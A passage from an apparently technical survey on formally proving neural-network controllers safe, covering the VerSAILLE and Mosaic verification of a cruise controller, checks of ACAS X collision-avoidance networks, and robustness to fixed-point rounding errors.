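VerSAILLE then gives the verifier a search problem: find a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network's output makes the monitor false. If the verifier shows that no such state exists, the network inherits the safety proof. Writing N for the network, the theorem is

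```
2Bp > v²  →  [(a := N(p, v);  t := 0;  {p′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T})*] p > 0
```

The proof is by induction on the number of rounds. Suppose the car satisfies the invariant after n rounds. The verifier has checked every such state, so the network's next command satisfies the monitor, which means the envelope could have chosen it too. The dL proof shows that no command the envelope can choose takes the car out of the invariant within T seconds. So the car still satisfies the invariant after n + 1 rounds, and the verifier's result applies again. Because this holds for every n, checking a single round covers a trip of any length.

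The first section's check on gaps of 40 to 45 metres failed because a car could leave that region within one round. Here, the car stays within the invariant as long as its commands satisfy the monitor.

Since dL has no notation for neural networks, Teuber and colleagues describe the network N by a program that sets a⁺ to an arbitrary number, discards the run unless that number equals the network's output, and then assigns it to a. If a test discards every run, a box formula is vacuously true, as in the example of the robot with no permitted speed. That can't happen here, because a network has an output for every input and so one value always passes the test. The theorem covers networks with most common kinds of neuron, but their verifier supports only one kind.

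### Why the query is nonlinear, and how Mosaic handles it

The invariant contains v², and the monitor contains the square of v + a⁺T, which when expanded multiplies the network's input v by its output a⁺. Standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions, written as limits on the inputs followed by a list of unsafe outputs. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote Mosaic, an algorithm that turns the query into many small linear queries that an existing verifier can handle.

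Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight pieces. Take the condition that the gap is at least the braking distance, with B = 100 and closing speeds v from 0 to 100. A gap of 12.5 is enough if v is at most 50, and a gap of 50 is enough if v is above 50. At a closing speed of 60 and a gap of 40, the true braking distance is only 18, but the condition cannot be confirmed from this approximation, which requires a gap of 50. Mosaic keeps the exact condition alongside the approximation for later use.

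Mosaic then divides the input space into tiles that do not overlap. Within a tile, every linear condition on the inputs is either true throughout or false throughout, so the verifier receives a linear query. The conditions on the outputs can also combine in many ways. Mosaic collects all the unsafe outputs for a tile into one query, whereas a simpler algorithm would send one query for each combination and make the verifier analyse the same inputs repeatedly. For the cruise controller, Mosaic produces 20 queries, while treating every combination separately could produce up to about 2,400.

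The approximation makes the unsafe set slightly too large, so the verifier cannot miss a violation but may report false ones. To filter these out, Mosaic checks each reported violation exactly. A ReLU neuron returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of ReLU neurons is a single linear function wherever the same neurons are active. Each reported violation lies in a polygon in the plane of p and v on which the same neurons are active, and Mosaic replaces the network by its linear function there. An exact solver for polynomial formulas then decides whether the polygon contains a point that violates the original, curved condition. The solver has only two unknowns, p and v, however many neurons the network has.

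As a result, Mosaic is sound and complete for such networks. If it reports that the network is safe, there is no violation, and if a violation exists, Mosaic finds it, given enough time. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and doubly exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits controllers with a few inputs and at most a few hundred neurons. The largest network in the study had 270 neurons.

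### What the verifier found

Teuber and colleagues trained two networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from trial and error in a simulator. One has two layers of 64 neurons and the other has four. They checked both, along with a retrained version of the larger one, at several levels of approximation on a laptop processor:

| Approximation | Small network | Large network | Large network, retrained |
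|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s |
| coarse | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s |
| medium | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s |
| fine | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s |

With approximation, the runs took between 47 and 300 seconds. A coarse approximation was always faster than none because it let the verifier dismiss many false violations early, but a finer one sometimes took more time than it saved. With the coarse setting, the exact solver still had to reject 1,889 false regions for the large network.

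The large network was unsafe. It chose commands that violated the monitor on about 3 percent of inputs, and a simulated run crashed after one such command near a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25. In the verified setting, T is 0.1 and A and B are both 100, so the braking distance in that state is 3.125 and the car can still avoid a collision. But if it holds its speed for one round, the gap shrinks to 2.5, which is less than the braking distance, and a collision becomes unavoidable. The monitor requires a deceleration of at least 21.6 in that state.

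The verifier lists every region with a violation, and Teuber and colleagues retrained the network with about 13 percent of the training runs starting inside those regions. After two rounds, the network was safe except at gaps below 0.08 with closing speeds of at most 2. An emergency brake can take over in those states, so the infinite-horizon guarantee applies to the network together with this small backup. For the smaller network, they report running times but not whether the verifier found it safe.

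The verifier covered only gaps up to 100 and closing speeds between −200 and 200, because a network's behaviour far outside its training data is of little interest. Teuber and colleagues therefore added a test to the model that discards every run that leaves these ranges. If the car falls more than 100 behind, the theorem no longer covers it, unless it comes back into range in a state that satisfies the invariant. The paper gives no units, but in metres and seconds a braking rate of 100 is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, far more than any road car can manage. The dL proof holds for every positive A, B and T, so a realistic car would need only a new network and a new run of the verifier. The envelope also allows for no error in the measurements or the arithmetic, which the section on fixed-point arithmetic discusses.

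Teuber and colleagues compared their tool with four tools from the 2022 edition of the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on. These four tools compute all the states that the closed loop can reach within a fixed time. They were tried in a total of 30 configurations on a patch covering 0.009 percent of the states, and only one tool could prove anything. It took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, a single round. The VerSAILLE check of the retrained network took 124 seconds for the whole range. The comparison favours VerSAILLE, since its verifier is given an invariant, while a bounded-time tool has to track the car's motion from scratch. But more computing time would not have given the bounded-time tools a proof for all time, because they can only track the motion for a finite period. Newer tools of this kind are faster, but *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on one of them,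 still defines safety over a fixed number of steps.

The researchers also tried to use one of the bounded-time tools to prove that no run leaves the invariant within a round, which would have been enough for an infinite-horizon guarantee. The tool accepts only regions with straight edges, so they had to cut out states near the curved boundary, where most of the errors occur. With one choice of settings, the tool then verified the original network on a range of gaps, even though that network is known to cause crashes. On the exact query, six general-purpose solvers ran out of time or memory or returned no answer.

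### A front car that can brake

The most doubtful assumption in this model is that the car in front keeps a constant speed. When both cars travel at the same speed, the invariant accepts any positive gap, so a car may follow a metre behind another at motorway speed. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) drops this assumption for a highway scenario that the ABZ 2025 conference set as a challenge. In its model, the other car may change its acceleration at any moment and brake as hard as it can. The controlled car reacts at irregular intervals of at most T seconds, and its brakes may deliver less than full power, but never less than a guaranteed minimum.

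The main condition now compares two stopping points. If both cars brake, the controlled car with its guaranteed braking b and the other with its strongest braking B, they must come to rest with at least a car's length L between their reference points:

```
x_own + v_own²/(2b) + L  <  x_other + v_other²/(2B)
```

Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second, and the controlled car brakes at b = 4 m/s² while the car ahead brakes at B = 8 m/s². The controlled car needs 112.5 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 56.25, so the gap between them must exceed 56.25 metres even though they are travelling at the same speed. To allow anything other than hard braking, the envelope also requires room for the distance the controlled car could cover before its next decision. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that this envelope prevents collisions on a single lane for trips of any length, and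 proved a matching theorem for a car approaching from behind.

The networks in this study choose among braking, holding speed and accelerating by taking the largest of three outputs, rather than outputting an acceleration. The envelope permits a continuous range of accelerations, so Prebet and colleagues first had to prove that a controller limited to these three actions stays within it.

Before verifying anything, the researchers found that the networks supplied with the challenge did not match its written specification. In the specification, "brake" means that the car slows down. In the simulator's default configuration, the same command lowers a target speed by 5, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards the target. A car driving at 10 with a target of 20 accelerates when its network chooses to brake, because the new target is 15. The proved envelope did not apply to such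 a controller, so they trained a network whose commands set the acceleration directly.

That network failed verification. The verifier took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions of unsafe behaviour, and simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. Much of this is due to the training environment, where traffic hardly ever brakes sharply, the starting positions cover only a small part of the possible ones, and the controlled car always has full braking power, although the specification allows for less. In 1,000 test runs behind a car that braked hard, the network crashed 996 times, but it did not crash at all with a monitor based on the same envelope.

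For a second attempt, the researchers trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where the other cars often made emergency stops. It drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started in those regions produced thousands of crashes. The test runs are good evidence about the situations the test generator tends to produce, but the violations lay outside those situations.

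In 221 of the new crashes, even emergency braking did not help, which contradicted the theorem that braking keeps the car safe. The simulator caused this contradiction because it advances the cars in short time steps and simplifies their motion within each step. With finer steps, the crashes under emergency braking disappeared, but in almost all cases the crash caused by the network remained. Prebet and colleagues trusted their model over the simulator throughout. They justify this by the written specification, but note that such a document may not always exist. The study did not involve a real car, so it shows that the model and the simulator disagree, but not how closely either matches a real road.

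### Who supplies the envelope

VerSAILLE starts from an envelope and an invariant that someone has already proved safe, which is arguably the hard part. The braking condition for cruise control needs only school physics, but few systems are so simple. If the envelope forbids commands that are in fact safe, the verifier will reject good networks, so a failed check does not by itself show that a network would cause a crash.

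The dL proof has to be done only once per system. The same proof covers every network for that car, so after retraining only the network check runs again. Researchers have already proved envelopes for trains, cars, ground robots and aircraft, and the next section uses one of these for a network that warns pilots of collisions.

The other part is automation. In *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023), the user writes down the equations of motion, the available actions and the safety condition, and leaves blanks for the invariant and the tests. An algorithm fills in the blanks by treating control as a game against the environment. The simplest strategy is to pick one action and keep it up forever. For a train that must stop before a fixed point, that action is braking, and it works from states where the remaining distance exceeds v²/(2B). This is the cruise-control invariant with the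 fixed point in place of the car in front. The test for accelerating is whether the train will still satisfy the invariant one round later. If no single action is enough, the algorithm tries strategies that switch actions a limited number of times.

CESAR took 14 to 49 seconds on each of eight benchmarks, and KeYmaera X confirmed all the results. But CESAR handles only a finite list of actions, such as full braking and full acceleration, while a continuous cruise controller needs a rule for a whole range of outputs. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction and can also synthesise envelopes that guarantee reaching a goal. The user still has to write the model, and the underlying algebra becomes very slow as formulas grow.

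Other groups start from invariants that engineers already compute numerically. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) describes a pipeline that turns zonotopes, a type of many-sided region used in such computations, into envelopes with a formal proof. Control engineers also use control barrier functions, which are functions of the state that some available command can always keep from becoming negative. The margin 2Bp − v² is an example, because full braking keeps it constant. Many published barrier functions have no proof that such a command always exists. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (Panja and Platzer, 2026) derives rules for proving this in dL. If the barrier function is a ReLU network, the algorithm in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) can prove it valid or show that it is not.

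### A car that falls behind

A network that returns −B for every input satisfies the monitor in every state, because the envelope always permits full braking, so the safety theorem applies to it. In the verified setting, a car controlled by this network that starts at the same speed as the car in front would fall behind and leave the modelled range in less than a second and a half, whatever the starting gap. The model has no lower limit on the car's own speed, so the modelled car would eventually drive backwards. Prebet and colleagues model a car that stops at zero speed, but their theorem about the car in front does not require the stopped car to move off again.

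The limitation comes from how VerSAILLE transfers the proof. Every run of the network is also a run of the envelope, so a box formula, which covers all the envelope's runs, carries over to the network. A diamond formula, such as the arrival theorem of Bohrer and colleagues, does not, because it guarantees only that some run reaches the goal, and the network may never choose that run. Proving that the car keeps up with traffic would require a ranking function for this particular network, which the monitor does not provide. The only reason to expect these networks to keep up is that their training rewarded them for it.

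## Aircraft collision avoidance: what a check of the network alone misses

Teuber and colleagues modelled the cruise controller themselves, but for their largest case study they took both the envelope and the networks from earlier work on aircraft. The Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System, or ACAS X, is a US Federal Aviation Administration project meant to succeed TCAS, which all large commercial aircraft must carry today. When another aircraft, called the intruder, becomes a threat, ACAS X instructs the pilot on a display and by voice, for example to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The pilot then flies the manoeuvre.

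The system has to prevent near mid-air collisions, which Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) define in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The forbidden zone around each aircraft is therefore shaped like a hockey puck. Teuber and colleagues write "or" instead of "and", which would count two airliners at the same altitude 50 miles apart as a near collision. The "or" belongs in the condition for safety, which holds when two aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically. The envelope in their proof contains the correct condition, so the slip does not affect the result.

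### From a table to a set of networks

ACAS X chooses its instructions, called advisories, from a table of scores. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action can lead to several next states with known probabilities. A near collision carries a large penalty. Each advisory also carries a small one, because pilots will not accept a system that keeps interrupting them. An algorithm computes each advisory's score, which is its expected total penalty, at every point on a grid of states. In flight, the system interpolates between grid points and issues the advisory with the lowest score.

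The tables are too large for aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw output takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The table for ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, still exceeds 2 gigabytes after being reduced by a factor of about 180, while a current flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the scores. For an early prototype of ACAS Xu, 45 networks totaling under 3 megabytes replaced the table.

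### The first proofs about the networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of these 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds as input, and returns scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, which requires no action, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

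Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, and each neuron is either active or inactive, so a naive proof would have to go through up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear conditions. It lets neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after repeated repairs fail. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough. The main results were:

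| Required behaviour | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score of "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | proved for all |
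| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated |

Katz and colleagues considered the 35 violations acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement with the table, which they planned to fix by retraining. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic, and its checks on the accumulated error did not rule out a wrong verdict caused by rounding.

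None of these properties implies that the aircraft stay apart. Suppose the intruder is directly ahead, and the networks answer every "weak left" with "weak right" and every "weak right" with "weak left". No network ever issues "clear of conflict", so the property in the third row is true in every round, but the aircraft only wobbles by a degree or two and flies into the intruder. Similarly, the "strong right" property does not establish that a turn of 3 degrees per second, started at that distance, is enough to keep the aircraft apart. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to combine their results with a proof about the aircraft's motion. The 2026 network competition that Ladner and colleagues report on still uses the ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark.

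*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks and the aircraft together, using a rounded version of the state and working backwards from collisions. In part of a counterexample it lists step by step, an intruder approaches from behind and the distance falls from 4,208 to 1,787 feet in eleven steps. The networks keep advising a weak right turn and switch to a strong one only when the distance reaches 2,306 feet. Teuber and colleagues point out that rounding the state changes the system under analysis, so a proof by this method would apply only to the rounded system.

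### An envelope for vertical advisories

Jeannin and colleagues took the opposite route and began with the motion. They studied the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, which tells pilots only to climb or descend. In their dL model, the horizontal closing speed s and the intruder's vertical speed are constant. Each advisory consists of a direction and a target vertical speed, and the pilot may fly any path that complies with it. Complying means that the aircraft has already reached the target speed or is accelerating towards it at no less than a fixed rate, which is a quarter or a third of gravity depending on the advisory. For an upward advisory, let H(t) be the altitude the aircraft gains in t seconds if the pilot does the bare minimum. With the intruder at horizontal distance r and relative height h, the advisory is safe if

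```
for every t ≥ 0:   |r − s·t| > 500   or   h < H(t) − 100
```

At every future moment, the intruder is then either outside the puck's radius or more than 100 feet below the lowest path the pilot may fly. A mirrored condition covers downward advisories. Write Safe for the condition that applies to the current advisory. In outline, the theorem is

```
Safe  →  [( (skip ∪ (choose a new advisory; ?Safe));
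            a := *;  {r′ = −s, h′ = −v, v′ = a & the pilot complies} )*]
         (|r| > 500  or  |h| > 100)
```

where v is the aircraft's vertical speed relative to the intruder's. The option `skip`, which keeps the current advisory, means that the system always has a permitted action. The loop invariant is Safe itself, so the theorem covers encounters of any length and any number of changes of advisory. It does not cover a pilot who ignores an advisory, because the condition after the & sign discards those runs.

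The phrase "for every t" is convenient in a proof but useless for checking billions of states quickly. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived an equivalent condition without it, consisting of several polynomial cases, and proved the equivalence in KeYmaera X. A direct proof with the polynomial cases had been much harder. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this replacement as a test case for carrying proofs over to rewritten models. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) uses a logic for games to verify further models of the system.

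Jeannin and colleagues then compared the envelope with the actual ACAS X table at each of the 648 billion states for which the table stores scores. This took about eight days on ten 48-core machines. In one state, an aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second towards an intruder that is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally, and that gap closes at 200 feet per second. If the aircraft keeps climbing, it is 560 feet above the intruder when they pass 20 seconds later. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the aircraft follows this advisory by levelling off at a quarter of gravity, it gains only 68 more feet, and the intruder passes 32 feet above it. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulation and was already correcting it.

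The system gave an unsafe advisory when a safe one was available in about 15 billion of the 196 billion states without a previous advisory, depending on the assumed pilot behavior. The designers regarded many of these cases as false alarms, because the system can still correct a mild early advisory later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second, more permissive envelope that allows an advisory if a follow-up can still prevent the collision. Between 32 million and 899 million states violated it. The comparison tests the grid points thoroughly but does not cover the interpolated scores between them.

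### Two safe networks and six unsafe ones

Researchers had also compressed a simplified, open-source version of the vertical system into nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons and takes as input the relative height, both vertical speeds and the time τ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It outputs nine scores, and the highest determines the next advisory. Earlier studies had proved these networks safe in some special cases and unsafe in others. Teuber and colleagues used VerSAILLE to check them against the stricter envelope, in which every advisory must be safe even if the pilot follows it forever.

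The analysis covered intruders in level flight, relative heights up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of the pilot's own aircraft up to 100 feet per second, and τ from 6 to 40 seconds. The invariant requires the previous advisory to be safe, so a violation means a network replaced a safe advisory with an unsafe one.

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
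| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The eight checks took about 28 hours in total on a laptop processor. Most of that time went into listing every region with a violation, since the first violation turned up within 2 to 84 minutes. The number of regions is a poor measure of danger because they differ in size. For the "do not climb" network, the straight-line approximation of the envelope produced false violations that only the exact check in Mosaic could rule out.

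In one counterexample, the network reverses an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and advises a descent at the same rate. A near collision follows six seconds later. A late reversal is dangerous because the aircraft needs time to change direction. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute), and an intruder flying level 60 feet below will be within 500 feet horizontally in six seconds. If the aircraft keeps climbing, it will then be 210 feet above the intruder. If it reverses at a third of gravity, the minimum acceleration for this advisory, it needs 4.7 seconds to reach the new vertical speed. After six seconds it is only 33 feet below its starting altitude and 27 feet above the intruder.

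An unsafe entry in the table does not prove that the complete system would cause a collision in every listed region, because a later advisory might still correct the mistake, though six seconds leaves little time for that.

### What the two proofs leave out

The check ignores every "clear of conflict" advisory. The strict envelope excludes this advisory because a pilot who hears it may fly at any vertical speed, and no advisory that allows this is safe forever. A network that always returned "clear of conflict" would therefore pass, although, unlike the cruise controller that always brakes, it would not prevent any collisions. Jeannin and colleagues' second envelope could close this gap because it permits "clear of conflict" only while some advisory will still be safe after the system's delay and the pilot's reaction time.

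The strict envelope also assumes that the pilot reacts instantly, whereas the ACAS X specification allows up to five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three seconds to respond to one that strengthens it. The envelope does not cover the network used when the previous advisory is "clear of conflict". That network issues the first warning in every encounter and is missing from the table.

Even for level intruders, having two safe networks does not make the system safe. If the "do not climb" network advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, that descent is safe, but the next decision comes from the network used after that advisory, and that network is unsafe. The induction over rounds works only if every network that can take over has passed the check.

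The two networks found safe also fail if the intruder is climbing or descending. A partial search found a case in which the "do not climb" network advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and a near collision follows, and the reverse case for "do not descend". In both cases, the researchers interpreted the advised speed as relative to the intruder. It could also be relative to the ground, and the two interpretations agree only when the intruder flies level.

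Christensen and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still describe formal verification of these networks as limited to selected properties. They propose a different remedy, called a safety net, in which a program compares the network with the original table at every grid point (4,053,465 for each vertical network) and stores the correct advisory wherever the two differ. The best networks reproduce at least 97 percent of the points, and the combined system is more than ten times smaller than the vertical table and almost a thousand times smaller than the horizontal one. The combined system matches the table at every grid point, but it is not guaranteed to do so between them. Even a perfect copy of the table would not prevent collisions if the table itself contains advisories like the "do not climb" in Jeannin's example.

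### Nine advisories or a real number

The verifier's task is easier in one respect because the network chooses from nine advisories. For each advisory, the envelope gives a curved condition on the state alone, and the network's part of the query is a set of linear comparisons between scores. The cruise-control query was harder in this respect because it multiplied the network's output by its input. But the aircraft query is far larger, with up to 112 separate conditions. For one network, expanding it naively could have produced 39 trillion cases, which Mosaic reduced to 19,000 queries.

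Choosing among advisories also lets the system's output jump. The nine scores change continuously with the state, but the advisory switches abruptly from climb to descend where their two scores are equal. Suppose a ReLU network returned a vertical acceleration instead, and an intruder in level flight is 40 seconds away. At 100 feet per second, the aircraft can climb at most 4,000 feet in that time, so an intruder that starts 8,000 feet above it will still be above when they pass. An intruder that starts 8,000 feet below will still be below. The final height difference depends continuously on the starting height, because the network and the motion are both continuous. For some starting height in between, the difference is therefore zero, and the aircraft collide.

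Training cannot remove that collision. In the cruise-control example, the safe commands in each state formed a single interval, from full braking up to some limit, so a continuous network could stay inside it. With an intruder straight ahead, an aircraft may safely climb or descend but must not stay level, so the safe commands have a gap in the middle that a continuous controller has to cross somewhere.

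Genin and colleagues did a case study on collision-avoidance networks with a single acceleration output. Those networks and the exact formulas are not public, so Teuber and colleagues tried the case study's technique on their larger cruise-control network, where it had not finished after 50 hours. With any technique, a proof for such a collision-avoidance network has to exclude some starting heights unless the designer adds a switch, for example by training one network to climb and another to descend and fixing the choice between them early in the encounter.

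## Running the proved networks in fixed-point arithmetic

The cruise-control and aircraft proofs treat a network's output as an exact real number, but a chip stores each number with a limited number of digits. Small embedded chips often use fixed-point arithmetic, which represents every number as a multiple of some fixed fraction. If the fraction is 1/4, the chip can store 0.25 and 0.5 but not 0.45, and a chip that truncates turns 0.45 into 0.25. With n digits after the binary point, a truncation causes an error of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The total number of digits is fixed, so using more of them after the point reduces the range of values the chip can store. The chip rounds at almost every step of the network's computation, and each layer multiplies the errors of the previous layer by its weights.

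Floating-point formats, in which the position of the point varies with the size of the number, also round. In *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026), a controller that ran entirely on 16-bit floating-point numbers accumulated so much roundoff that its cost, a standard measure of control quality, came out as "not a number". Switching between 16 and 32 bits during the run avoided this and was 26.5 percent faster on average than using 32 bits throughout. This method aims for good performance, but a safety proof must guarantee that no rounding error can ever make the system unsafe.

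### A robot that rounds its speed

The robot that covers half its remaining distance to the wall each second (k = 0.5) is provably safe in exact arithmetic. But it can go through the wall if its speed can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres per second. When it is p = 0.4 metres from the wall, the correct speed is 0.2 metres per second. An error of 0.25 raises the speed to 0.45, and a second later p is −0.05, which is past the wall.

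A smaller error does less damage, but the safety property is still false. If the speed is always too high by a millionth of a metre per second, a robot that starts at 100 metres is half a micrometre past the wall after 26 rounds. Such errors also add up if the robot can only move forward. A robot that should stand still at the wall but creeps forward at this speed covers 8.6 centimetres in a day. Braking earlier does not give an infinite-horizon guarantee, because a robot that stops ten metres from the wall and then creeps forward at this speed still reaches it after about four months.

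Letting the robot reverse fixes this. If it drives at 0.5·(p − 0.5), it aims for a point half a metre from the wall and backs away whenever it is closer than that. With an error e in the speed, p becomes 0.5p + 0.25 − e after one round. Since e is at most 0.25, this is at least 0.5p, so p never becomes negative.

Errors weaken the arrival guarantee less than the safety guarantee. Under the original rule, the robot still gets at least 0.25 metres closer in every round while it is more than a metre from the wall, and it comes within a metre after at most eight rounds instead of seven. But errors of 0.25 can keep it up to half a metre away forever, so it is no longer guaranteed to converge to the wall. The modified robot, which covers the remaining distance in its last round, ends at exactly zero only if its speed is exact.

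### A game against the error

Earlier work by Harikishan, Ghosh and Lohar combined bounded errors of this kind with an analysis of the closed loop, but only for a finite time. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extended the guarantee to an unlimited time by building on VerSAILLE, the method behind the cruise-control proof. They describe the situation as a game between two players, Demon and Angel, in an extension of dL called differential game logic. Each round has four moves:

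1. Angel may change the sensor readings by a bounded amount.
2. Demon picks an action that the envelope permits.
3. Angel may change that action by a bounded amount.
4. Angel lets the plant move and decides when, within T seconds, the next round starts.

Angel also decides how many rounds to play, and Demon wins if the system stays safe throughout. Demon chooses the action and needs only one good action in each state, whereas in an ordinary box formula Angel makes all the choices, so every permitted action has to be safe. An envelope is robust if Demon has a winning strategy.

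No algorithm can decide all games of this kind. Teuber and colleagues therefore derived two conditions that contain only real arithmetic, which algorithms can decide. Without sensor errors, and for errors of at most δ in the action, they amount to:

```
envelope:  for every state x in the invariant there is an action u such that,
           for every error e with |e| ≤ δ, the envelope permits u + e in x

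network:   for every state x in the invariant and every error e with |e| ≤ δ,
           the envelope permits N(x) + e in x
```

The existing dL proof can be reused under both conditions. If the envelope permits the action even after the error, the induction from the cruise-control proof still holds without changes.

The envelope condition requires at least one permitted action in each state that stays safe under every error, even if errors would make many other permitted actions unsafe. The network condition requires that the particular action the network returns in each state stay safe under every error. If a network passes, the envelope passes too, because u = N(x) is an action that satisfies the envelope condition. No network can pass if the envelope fails, so it makes sense to check the envelope first. Otherwise, a failed network check could be due to the network, its error bound or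 the envelope.

For the robot with T = 1 and a top speed of 10, the two conditions can be read off the speeds that an envelope permits when the robot is at the wall:

| Permitted speeds | At p = 0 | Always has an action | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ≤ v ≤ p | none | no | no |
| 0 ≤ v ≤ p | only 0 | yes | no |
| −10 ≤ v ≤ p | −10 to 0 | yes | for errors up to 5 |

An error of up to δ in either direction can put the speed anywhere in an interval of length 2δ, and the envelope must permit all of it. In the last row, the permitted interval at the wall has length 10, so the largest tolerable error is 5, half the top speed. If a second wall is at distance W from the first, an error must also not carry the robot further than W/2 in one round.

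Setting δ to zero turns the interval into a single point, so the envelope condition requires only that every state has some permitted action. The speed rule 1 ≤ v ≤ p lacked this property. Teuber and colleagues call it liveness, which lets them describe robustness as liveness under errors. Liveness in this sense does not require the robot to ever arrive.

The network condition was tested on a simple formula in place of a network, v = M − 100/(p + 10), where p is the measured distance to the wall and v is the speed towards it. With M = 10, the robot stops exactly at the wall, and a proof in exact arithmetic shows that it is safe. With M = 9.5, it stops about 53 centimetres away and reverses if it gets closer. KeYmaera X proved this version safe for errors of up to 0.25 metres in the measured distance and 0.25 metres per second in the speed, both with one wall and with two walls 100 metres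 apart. If the robot is at the wall, the measured distance is 0.25 metres too large and the speed is 0.25 metres per second too high, the robot still backs away, but at only 6 millimetres per second.

An envelope may be robust even if it fails the check, because the check covers every state in the invariant, including states that no run reaches. Many dL proofs avoid this problem because they allow the system to start anywhere in the invariant.

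### Brakes that have to be exact

The cruise-control envelope failed the check because it lets the car come so close that only full braking is safe. In the last round of the earlier example, the gap was 9.035 metres, and full braking at 5 metres per second squared would stop the car one centimetre short of the car in front. If the car brakes at 4.9 instead, it needs 9.21 metres to stop and hits the car in front at 1.3 metres per second. The envelope permitted commands from −5 to −4.95 in that state, which leaves room for errors of up to 0.025. This interval shrinks further as the spare distance approaches zero, so no positive error bound works for every state.

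Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope so that it no longer relies on exact full braking, and proved the new version safe and robust in KeYmaera X. Basic physics shows what such a repair requires. If errors can reach δ, the car can command −B + δ in an emergency, and its actual braking then lies between B − 2δ and B. The envelope should therefore rely on braking of at most b = B − 2δ. While the gap is closing, the invariant becomes 2bp > v², and the envelope always permits every acceleration from −B to −b. This interval has length 2δ, as the robustness condition requires.

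An error bound of 1.0 has little effect on the required gap in the verified setting but would be very large for a real car. Full braking in the original check was 100, so the new error bound of 1.0 makes b 98, and the required gap at a closing speed of 50 grows only from 12.5 to 12.76. For a car with full braking of 5, the same error bound would reduce b to 3, and the required gap at a closing speed of 10 would grow from 10 to 16.7 metres.

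The retrained network with 256 neurons from the original proof also satisfied the stricter specification. The check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2.02 minutes without the error allowance, probably because the new specification has more logical cases and so produces more queries for the verifier. The allowance covers only errors in the network's output. The proof still assumes exact measurements of the gap and the closing speed, although the method can handle sensor errors, as it did for the robot.

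### From an error bound to a circuit

If a network passes verification with errors up to δ, the proof also covers any implementation that stays within δ of the exact network. A tool called Daisy searches for one that takes up little space on the chip. It bounds the worst-case roundoff by computing a range that must contain each value. Starting from a very short number format, it lengthens all numbers together until the bound is at most δ. It then tries to shorten individual numbers without exceeding δ and picks the result with the smallest estimated size. Daisy handles plain sequences of arithmetic well but not loops or matrices, so the researchers added one step that writes out the network operation by operation and another that restores the loops after tuning.

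The robot's formula shows how much an error budget can save. A 32-bit version has a worst-case error of about 0.000005, far below the 0.25 that the proof allows, and takes 68 clock cycles. Using the whole budget, Daisy produced a version with at most 17 bits per number that takes 30 cycles. The networks left much less room:

| Network | Error bound δ | Check without errors | Check with errors | Bits needed if all numbers have equal length | Clock cycles |
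|---|---|---|---|---|---|
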